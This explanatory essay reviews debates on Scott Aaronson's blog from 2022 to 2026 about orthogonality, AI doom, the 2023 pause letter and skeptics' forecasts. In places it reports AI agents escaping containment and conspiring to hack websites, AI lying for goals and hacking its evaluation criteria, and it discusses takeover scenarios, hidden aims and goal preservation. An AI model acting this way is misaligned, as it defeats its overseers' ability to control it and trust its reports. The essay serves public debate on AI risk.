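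Bouely (#11) called the Faust parameter insane, asked whether Aaronson would bet his children's lives at those odds, and noted that everyone else would die in the catastrophe too. Aaronson replied (#15) that the answers might let his children live for millions of years, or save them from some ordinary cause of death, but he did not say why he could accept the bet on everyone else's behalf. Nepeta (#48) suggested that people who want very long lives might do better with cryonics (preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them) and slow, careful work on AI.

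### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (#20) objected that all of Aaronson's evidence came from human beings, who share most of their emotions and desires and, in recent times, much of their culture. Learning may push human values in a common direction without pushing an alien mind the same way. He wrote that reflection has several "fixpoints", sets of values that a mind would choose to keep after thinking about them. Someone who starts with human feelings may settle on kindness, while an AI that starts out wanting paperclips can ask whether changing its goal would lead to more paperclips, see that it would not, and keep the goal.

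In his reply (#23), Aaronson said he had never denied that such a mind could exist, and he accepted the thesis if it claimed only that. His own claim was about the minds that people are likely to build. He expected these to resemble GPT, with no single fixed goal, and to learn what the world is like and what they ought to do in it together. As for the human evidence, he asked what other kind he could have when only introspecting and blogging. He was "a few orders of magnitude more pessimistic" than Yudkowsky about how much anyone could learn about future AI by sitting and thinking.

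This made the disagreement largely a practical one about how often training produces a mind with terrible goals, and nobody in the thread had data on that.

In comment #26, dankane asked why introspection, if it teaches so little, had made Aaronson confident that AI would have humanlike values without anyone programming them in. Aaronson answered (#27) that he was far from confident. He said his analogies only lowered the probability of doom until he could not say whether it was higher or lower than the probability that AI would save the world. In a last comment (#46), to which Aaronson did not reply, dankane granted that the single example of humanity might support that comparison, but did not see how it could bring anyone near 98 percent confidence.

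He could have given a partial answer, because his 2 percent also allowed for futures in which AI never becomes more than a tool. Suppose that an independent superintelligence has one chance in ten of appearing and, if it does, one chance in five of killing everyone. Together these give 2 percent, and one in five is not especially optimistic. But if the superintelligence has one chance in two of appearing, the same 2 percent requires 96 percent confidence that it would spare us, which human history cannot support. Aaronson never gave separate estimates for the two probabilities. Michael M (#151) shared his sympathy for the future alien and also doubted that intelligence and goals are perfectly orthogonal, but thought that all the arguments against doom together might reduce its probability from 50 percent to 10.

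Yudkowsky came back to the post that May in an EconTalk interview, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023). According to Ted (#177), he spent about eight minutes on Aaronson's argument and did not summarize it quite fairly, perhaps for lack of time. A LessWrong post, *EconTalk podcast Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI*, described the reaction of the show's usual audience as mixed at best.

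In July the two men argued directly on another podcast, and Aaronson posted the transcript. It opens with Yudkowsky's warning about something much smarter than us that "does not care about you one way or the other". The same danger, indifference, had come up in another exchange in the March thread. hnau (#68) had asked why a mind that understood everything and needed nothing from us should share our values. Aaronson replied (#70) that if such a mind concluded he should not exist, perhaps he ought to agree with it. He called himself "just enough of a moral realist" to expect that wisdom would rule out killing people for paperclips. (A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes.) In a comment Aaronson did not answer, TGGP (#95) pointed out that an AI might kill us without judging whether people should exist, simply because it had a use for our atoms, as humans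 have wiped out species by taking over their habitats.

Yudkowsky had once been closer to Aaronson's mood. Jordan (#156) quoted his 1998 statement that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, and that he would side with "Them" if it came down to "Us or Them".

### Single goals and perfect lies

Boaz Barak (#7), a Harvard computer scientist, doubted the doomers' case partly because he saw no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to pursue a single goal when current systems do not. He also argued that if an AI did stick to the objective its makers gave it, the risk would be much easier to reduce. Aaronson cited him on this point in his reply to Yudkowsky. But raginrayguns (#41) did not find the absence of a final goal reassuring, and mentioned the Martians in Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*, who might destroy the Earth for essentially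 aesthetic reasons. Neither Barak nor Aaronson responded to this.

Barak's second reason addressed the doomers' fear of an AI that hides its aims until it can strike. He argued that AI does nothing perfectly. More than a decade after the breakthrough in image recognition, systems trained on enormous amounts of data for exactly that task still mislabeled pictures embarrassingly often, and he expected AI to be no more reliable at lying.

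The events of 2026 only partly support Barak's argument. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) counts AI agents that break out of containment and conspire to hack websites among the warning signs that have now arrived. These agents were found out, as Barak would have predicted, but they had still broken out. His argument is stronger against a takeover that depends on keeping one secret perfectly than against many agents that each misbehave undetected for a while.

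Barak later argued in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that detection is more important than prevention, and that alignment means robust, reasonable compliance rather than love of humanity. If he is right, developers should not count on a smarter AI being kind.

### If Aaronson is right about people

Lattice (#126) thought that the danger would be greater if intelligence does make people more moral. In that case, the people most able to do harm have tended to be the least inclined to, which has given society some protection. AI would remove that protection by giving intelligence to people who lack the morality that usually comes with it. Lattice expected "a billion racist Shakespeares" well before any superintelligence. Tyson (#136) agreed that the bullies might get the nerds' powers without working for them.

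Aaronson did not reply, although he had already written (#80) that, for the near future, he worried far more about terrible people misusing AI than about an AI with terrible intentions of its own. He could have said that, by his own thesis, an AI clever enough to do the bully's work would be more inclined to refuse. That reply would require a fairly strong link between intelligence and morality in machines, which is what Yudkowsky had asked him to show.

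Jisk (#176) tried to put numbers on Yudkowsky's point about human evidence. Jisk estimated that all people share 80 percent of their values and that all except psychopaths share about 95 percent, so that Hitler and Bertrand Russell differ only within the last 5. An AI would share perhaps 20 percent, such as a desire for security, and training might add another 20. Jisk concluded that the remaining gulf would be five times the widest gap between humans. The arithmetic is wrong, since a gulf of 60 points is three times the widest human gap if psychopaths are counted and twelve times if they are not, and the percentages are guesses anyway. Jisk is still right that a correlation among people who are nearly alike may not hold for a very different mind. How different a language model would be is a separate question. Zhenghao (#161) argued that AI learns from what humans have written, including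 their values, and so could be no better or worse than humans can be. Aaronson did not reply to either commenter.

### The 2025 book thread

Two years later Aaronson had moved much closer to Yudkowsky on the danger of AI, but only slightly on orthogonality. He read a draft of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and in a post with the same title he urged everyone who cares about the future to read the book. He admitted that around 2008 he had followed his colleagues in thinking such worries comically premature. Since then AI systems had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria used to evaluate them, and companies had dropped their safety commitments when these got in the way. He thought even readers who agreed with only a quarter of the book would want governments to be more cautious.

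He still doubted whether self-replicating nanotechnology could consume the surface of the earth within days without running into some practical bottleneck. He also doubted whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice", a question he was about to debate with Soares at the LessOnline conference.

On the eve of the debate, a reader called matt (#14) offered Aaronson an argument against the orthogonality thesis. Just as athletes in different sports need much the same coordination and timing, he argued, an AI that wanted paperclips and an AI that wanted to cure disease would both begin by advancing science and industry. Aaronson replied (#23) that this was instrumental convergence, which the doomers also believe in. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more knowledge and resources, so minds with very different goals will seek many of the same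 things. Orthogonality is about whether intelligence affects the goals themselves. In human terms, Aaronson wrote, it is the belief that having a PhD does not make anyone less likely to become a Nazi. He was skeptical of strong forms of the thesis but did not think the answer was obvious.

Luke (#54) argued that people already defy their biological programming through celibacy, contraception and nature conservation. This example supports the doomers' case at least as much as his. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people often want other things. An AI trained to be kind may likewise end up wanting something else.

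Uspring (#99) raised a better objection to Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would refuse to change its goal for the same kind of reason that Gandhi, who does not want to kill, would refuse a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Uspring thought that Gandhi might take a pill that made him more intelligent and persuasive, even if it might also change his values, and that an AI might do the same. He or she added that humanity was taking such a pill by building AI at the risk of its own survival. If so, an AI's goals may be less stable than Yudkowsky supposed, although nothing in the example suggests that they would drift toward kindness.

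In the exchange most relevant to Aaronson's 2023 argument, Y (#70) asked whether we were counting on AI to be more moral than we are. Aaronson replied (#71) that ChatGPT was already better than any human in certain respects, since it will help people at any hour without getting tired or annoyed, like a dog that never stops chasing a stick. But an AI more powerful than any human, he said, would plausibly also have to be more moral than any human, and he found the thought of one with only average human morality terrifying. This is a much higher standard than his 2023 argument needed. A modest link between intelligence and good goals might make a paperclip maximizer unlikely, but it would not give a superintelligence better morals than the people whose writing it learned from.

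Other readers asked what anyone should do about the danger. The commenter matt (#13) thought ten years of warnings had achieved nothing for alignment, because useful work on it requires an actual AI. Aaronson agreed (#19), and added that Yudkowsky had arguably helped to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, and with them the race he feared, by calling attention to the possibility of powerful AI. But Aaronson thought there were now straightforward things to ask for. When Nick Drozd (#37) demanded a specific policy, Aaronson named SB 1047 (#38), a California bill that the governor had vetoed. The bill would have required AI companies to disclose safety plans and protect their models from espionage. It would also have protected whistleblowers and created liability for damage by models that cost more than about $100 million to train.

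Drozd (#51) reminded Aaronson that he had once called the same bill mild and basically irrelevant to the doomers' concerns. Drozd also thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that capable models could cost far less than the bill's threshold. Aaronson replied (#53) that the public overestimated DeepSeek's achievement, which had relied on expensive chips and on the work of companies further ahead, and that the bill would have been only a first step. Julian (#40) had a more basic objection, that liability and disclosure do nothing to give an AI better goals.

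The mathematician John Baez (#75) joked that the book would not have sold as *If Anyone Builds It, There's a Nonnegligible Chance That Everyone Dies*. Aaronson answered (#76) that he or Baez could write that one, and that the actual title was a reasonable summary of what Yudkowsky believes.

### The position in 2026

In September 2026 Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilization would face in our lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong. He recalled that twenty years earlier, skeptical computer scientists said they would panic when AI agents escaped and conspired, and when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Both had now happened. An OpenAI model had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow.

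Aaronson did not mention the orthogonality thesis, but these events bear on it. In 2023 he had fallen back on a claim about the minds that people were likely to build. Now AI could outdo human mathematicians, yet some agents were escaping and conspiring "in fanatical pursuit of whatever strange goals they have", as he phrased the old warning. They did not necessarily want to kill anyone, but their behavior was far from the pursuit of wisdom he had hoped for, and it suggests that greater ability does not reliably bring better conduct. He urged mathematicians who wanted to confront what was coming to join colleagues who had moved into alignment research.

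## The skeptics and the call to pause AI

Aaronson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what goals a superintelligent AI would have, while the skeptics doubted that anyone was on the way to building one. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker set out the skeptics' view in an essay in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. Aaronson published the essay in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), with his own response and Pinker's rejoinder. It came out of an email discussion about scaling, or making the same kind of model larger and training it on more text. Two other participants, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, had been collecting GPT-3's silliest mistakes.

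Pinker thought these mistakes were good evidence that people do not use language the way GPT-3 does. The model needed half a trillion words of training text, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. He thought the question of whether scaling would lead to "artificial general intelligence" was badly posed. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By that definition, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so he expected engineers to build better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

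Aaronson admitted that he could not define general intelligence, so he offered an example. Suppose an AI says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. With similar copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, people would soon have little intellectual work left except understanding the results. If a brain is a kind of computer, such an AI is possible in principle, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

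Pinker replied that Einstein was no genius in many areas, and cited his belief that only a world government could save mankind. He also argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster hardly helps. Aaronson correctly answered in the first comment that he had first imagined an AI with Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that search, and then added the speed. Pinker's stronger argument was that faster thinking doesn't speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials. But that limit does not apply to mathematics, which needs no laboratory.

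### Two camps with one demand

By February 2023 the argument had moved from what the models could become to whether they should exist. Microsoft had just released a chatbot, code-named Sydney, that declared its love for a New York Times reporter. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson wrote that the "ethics" and "alignment" camps despised each other and agreed on almost nothing, but that both now wanted companies to stop scaling generative AI or keep it from the public, which left moderates like him to resist.

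He thought it was consistent to fear GPT because it worked too well. He had more trouble with people who called it a glorified autocomplete and also wanted it shut down at once. He saw contempt for ordinary users in this position, since the experts who held it seemed sure that they themselves would not be fooled.

Aaronson's first reason for letting the models exist was curiosity, since people had never before had anything to converse with except other people. He also noted that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He suggested that wonder should outweigh fear until the harm reached perhaps 0.001 percent of what we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He worried that if researchers called every rude or mistaken answer a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening before the serious problems arrived.

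He also compared the opponents of AI with the antinuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s, who were certain they were saving the world but prolonged its dependence on fossil fuels. One reader (#3) objected that the activists probably expected oil to run out soon anyway and could not have foreseen the result. The comparison is a reason to be wary of certainty, including certainty that a new technology should go ahead.

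### The pause letter

A month later more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Marcus and Davis, signed an open letter to call for a six-month pause in scaling models such as GPT. They wanted governments to impose the pause if necessary. Yudkowsky wrote in Time that this was far too little. He wanted all scaling to stop until someone solved alignment, and was willing to enforce the ban with military strikes on data centers. The ethics camp split. As Aaronson later summed it up (#161), Marcus and Davis accepted the doomers' offer of an alliance, while three other prominent critics, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Arvind Narayanan, denounced it.

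In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asked the signatories four questions. Would they also have paused the printing press, radio and the internet? Why six months, rather than six weeks or six years? How would anyone know when it was safe to resume? And had they been ridiculing GPT until about a week earlier? He thought the doomers could answer all four. They would say that AI is different because it could be to us what we are to orangutans, that six months is better than nothing, that it will be safe to resume when we can explain mathematically why an AI will do no harm, and that GPT-4 is terrifying because it is so impressive.

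He did not rule out supporting a pause. He wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to change his mind, and he invited readers to persuade him to sign. He said he was answering for himself, not for OpenAI, and he told a reader who asked that he owned no equity in the company (#175).

Damian (#16) gave the most thorough response to the invitation. On the printing press question, he imagined a radio that picks up music with one vacuum tube, signals from anywhere on earth with ten, and the thoughts of mammals with a hundred. Its inventors cannot explain why and have just ordered a thousand more tubes. He would have paused that radio. He would resume scaling AI once researchers had the equivalent of a fire alarm, some way to tell whether going ahead was creating an immediate danger. In a second comment (#26), he argued that companies should pause now for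 practice, just as a building's sprinklers should be tested before there is a fire.

Others defended the six-month pause. Yevgeny Liokumovich (#76), who had signed the letter, agreed that six months was too short for much progress on alignment, but thought it might be long enough for rival companies to show that they could stop together. Mr_Squiggle (#150) pointed out that scientists had suspended some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, worked out safety guidelines and then relaxed the restrictions. This is a good answer to the worry that a pause would never end, although those scientists were not working for companies racing to sell a product.

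Alex Olshevsky (#129), another signatory, made the best argument about the odds. Aaronson had written that he could as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world as destroying it, and did not see why destruction was a thousand or a million times likelier. Olshevsky asked him to imagine an engineer who says that for every story in which a new bridge collapses, there is another in which it stands. He argued that no society would build that bridge, and that Aaronson should sign even if doom was only a thousandth as likely as a good outcome. PaulP (#154) made the same point about boarding a plane with one's family.

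Aaronson did not reply to any of these comments. Pat (#4) had said early on that even odds would justify Yudkowsky's plan. Aaronson answered (#22) that he did not see why doom was any more likely than rescue, but Pat's argument required only even odds. Aaronson defended his position most fully in an answer to John Baez (#126). He wrote that a pause might or might not be a good idea if the dangers of AI were like those of radio or the internet, and that it was a desperate necessity only on Yudkowsky's assumptions. That is true, but the signatories only needed to show that a six-month delay would do less harm than the risk it removed.

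The letter was weakest on whether the delay would remove any risk. CB (#2) said that a pause would give China a six-month lead. Henry Kautz (#7) expected research funding to be lost for years rather than six months, and Adam Treat (#8) could not imagine Congress doing anything useful with the time. Eric S. Raymond (#71) predicted that some groups would announce a pause and secretly carry on, so that the most paranoid ones would end up with the most powerful AI. As a partial answer to these objections, one commenter (#19) said that the United States had already barred the chipmaker Nvidia from selling its best processors to China. Aaronson said (#14) that the signatories mainly hoped for a voluntary agreement among a few leading companies, with the time used for research rather than legislation.

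Boaz Barak (#45) made a more practical proposal, to restrict the release of existing models before restricting the development of new ones. He argued that existing models might already do harm, that outsiders can more easily check what a company sells than what it trains, and that a company that cannot sell a model has less reason to build it. lewikee (#140) suggested letting only researchers use the models, under government supervision. Aaronson (#143) found this extremely interesting but unworkable. He expected that people would get access through friends of friends, and that tens of millions of others would resent an elite for keeping such a useful tool to itself.

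The underlying disagreement was about whether more intelligence is good for the world. Andrei (#119) compared AI to a pill that doubles a person's IQ, and would give the pill only to moral people, because making a deadly virus is easier than distributing a vaccine in time. Aaronson (#125) would offer everyone a pill that turned them into von Neumann, and trust the 95 percent who were basically good to stop the rest. Phillip (#147) argued that good people already outnumber bad people by about that much, so the pill would only make everything more volatile. Aaronson is right only if intelligence helps defense at least as much as attack, and he gave no reason to think it does.

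### Are parrots dangerous?

Aaronson aimed his fourth question at signatories such as Marcus, who thought little of GPT but still wanted it paused. Hans Holander (#20) defended them, arguing that language models were dangerous because they combined real abilities with unreliability, like an airplane that can fly but shouldn't be approved for passengers. Over the following days he posted evidence that the models were unreliable: GPT-4 failed at programming problems it had not seen in training (#84), the news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted by software (#86), and ChatGPT invented scientific references (#177). He concluded that the models were "stochastic parrots", a common phrase for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them.

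Aaronson turned his answer into a separate post, *Quips are what I've got*, on 1 April. He wrote that Holander had berated him for not seeing that GPT was a hoax. "Hoax" was Aaronson's word, at least in this thread, and Holander later said he was a fan and had not meant to berate anyone (#26). Aaronson answered that if the models are parrots and scaling will not change that, they will never form a plan to take over the world or help anyone else form one. In that case, people would soon notice that the models are useless and abandon them, and a pause would only delay this.

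Readers replied that a parrot can do plenty of damage. A commenter called Some 1 (#1) listed rain dances and Ponzi schemes among the worthless things people spend their resources on. Aaronson answered (#3) that this argument also requires believing that most people are complete morons whom the government must protect. Holander accepted that belief (#26), but Tim McCormack (#6) pointed out that it wasn't needed, because fake articles were already filling search results and swindlers were already imitating people's voices. Aaronson replied (#9) that his watermarking work was meant to reduce this kind of abuse, which concedes that the danger is real.

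Peter (#133), a commenter in the earlier thread, had described how such harm could build up. When he asked ChatGPT about an open problem in mathematics, it correctly answered that the problem was unsolved, but then cited a nonexistent paper, attributing it to two real experts and a method they really use. Only a specialist would catch this. Wikipedia's volunteers can keep up with vandals because nonsense is usually easier to spot than to write, but they lose that advantage when a model can produce pages of plausible nonsense.

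Ilio (#50) and later Holander (#159 and #182) posted news reports about a Belgian man who had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, which his widow blamed for his death. The chatbot was not ChatGPT, and a single case cannot show what he would have done without it. Another reader (#162) pointed out that nobody knows how many suicides chatbots have prevented. Aaronson had asked about this kind of event, but he did not comment on it. Alexis Hunt (#5) had already warned him against waiting for a tragedy, arguing that most of AI's harm would show up only in statistics.

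The skeptics were therefore right that a system need not be intelligent to be dangerous, but that alone was not a reason to sign the letter. Fake articles, invented references and bad advice come from models already in use, and a pause in training new models would leave the existing ones in place. Barak's restrictions on release would have suited the skeptics' case much better. They would also have had a reason to support a halt to scaling if larger models became more convincing faster than they became more accurate. Tim Chirananthavat (#135) cited a test in which GPT-4 produced misinformation more readily than its predecessor, and Aaronson agreed (#137) that a smarter model might be better both at following safety instructions and at deceiving people.

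In the rest of *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson admitted that when intelligent people confidently hold opposite views, he can switch back and forth between them, but he has no worldview of his own with which to decide whether to pause AI. He mostly had quips, as a housemate at Cornell had complained in a written review decades earlier. This was the closest he came to a verdict on the letter, whose call for a pause the companies did not follow.

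### The predictions in December 2026

Several skeptics had said what they thought AI would never do, or what would change their minds. In the pause thread, Topologist Guy (#78) wrote that language models could not produce new ideas in mathematics, and Paul Pritchard (#96) wrote that he would not worry until GPT began proving deep theorems. In a thread that same month on why Aaronson was not terrified of AI, ZX-81 (#47), who had worked in the field for 30 years, thought that models might reach the level of human experts but did not see how they could go beyond the human knowledge they learn from. Aaronson (#52) found this entirely plausible. But for most of his career it had seemed just as plausible to him that such methods would never reach human level, so he no longer had an opinion.

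In September 2026 OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer has checked the proof. In November AI also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Topologist Guy was wrong, and Pritchard has the evidence he asked for. ZX-81's doubt was wrong as a forecast, though he was picturing a model that learns only from human text. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the models can learn things nobody has written down.

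In February 2023, Aaronson wrote that a model clever enough to be terrifying would surely also be clever enough to prove theorems that humans can't, perhaps including the Riemann hypothesis. He offered this as a consolation, since the world would at least not end through something boring. By the same logic, the proofs of 2026 remove one reason to think that terrifying models are still far away.

Aaronson wrote about his own error at greater length in *On being wrong about AI* in December 2023, after some doomers mocked him for having told Yudkowsky in 2009 that human-level AI could plausibly take thousands of years. He argued in his defense that almost nobody had foreseen what scaling would do, including Yudkowsky, who had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence. Davis (#2) admitted that he had not foreseen it even in 2019. Misha Belkin (#4) recalled that the theory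 of machine learning had seemed to rule it out.

But Aaronson still faulted himself for believing that he was being radically uncertain when he had demanded proof only from people who predicted a dramatic change, and never from those who expected things to stay much the same. ZX-81 had made the same one-sided demand when he asked for mathematical arguments that AI could surpass us (#54) without offering any that it could not. He did mention Rice's theorem (#47), which implies that no program can reliably answer interesting questions about the behavior of every other program. But people cannot do that either, so the theorem is no reason to think AI will stop at our level.

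The commenter whose prediction held up best was also a skeptic of a kind. In March 2023 shion arita (#130) bet that within 20 years an AI without true intelligence would solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis. The bet excluded programs that only check a huge number of cases, as in the computer proof of the four color theorem. shion arita reasoned that chess, Go and poetry had each seemed to require real intelligence until a machine managed without it, and expected this pattern to continue much further than most people believed.

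The mathematical part of the bet came true in three and a half years. The Navier–Stokes result fits the bet's terms best, because AI agents found the proof and did more than check cases. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. Even if he is right, the agents had to complete the proof.

But shion arita never said how to tell whether the system lacked true intelligence. The comment mentions awareness and an understanding of what one is doing, but gives no test for either. Solving the problem cannot be the test, because the point of the bet was that a machine could solve it without understanding. A skeptic can therefore consider the bet won, and a believer can consider it lost, even if they agree about everything the machine did. Aaronson was still having this argument in November 2025, on the podcast episode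 *Is AI Just a Tool?* (2025).

The more useful skeptics no longer claim that the models do not work. Narayanan, who had rejected the pause letter, wrote "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" with Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on its abilities. Pinker similarly thought that experiments would hold back a sped-up Einstein. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results can be verified and open-ended ones. The proofs of 2026 do not contradict this, because mathematics is the best example of work that a computer can check. Their argument about speed is less reassuring where AI agents act on their own, because the agents that broke out of containment that year did not have to wait for an organization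 to change.
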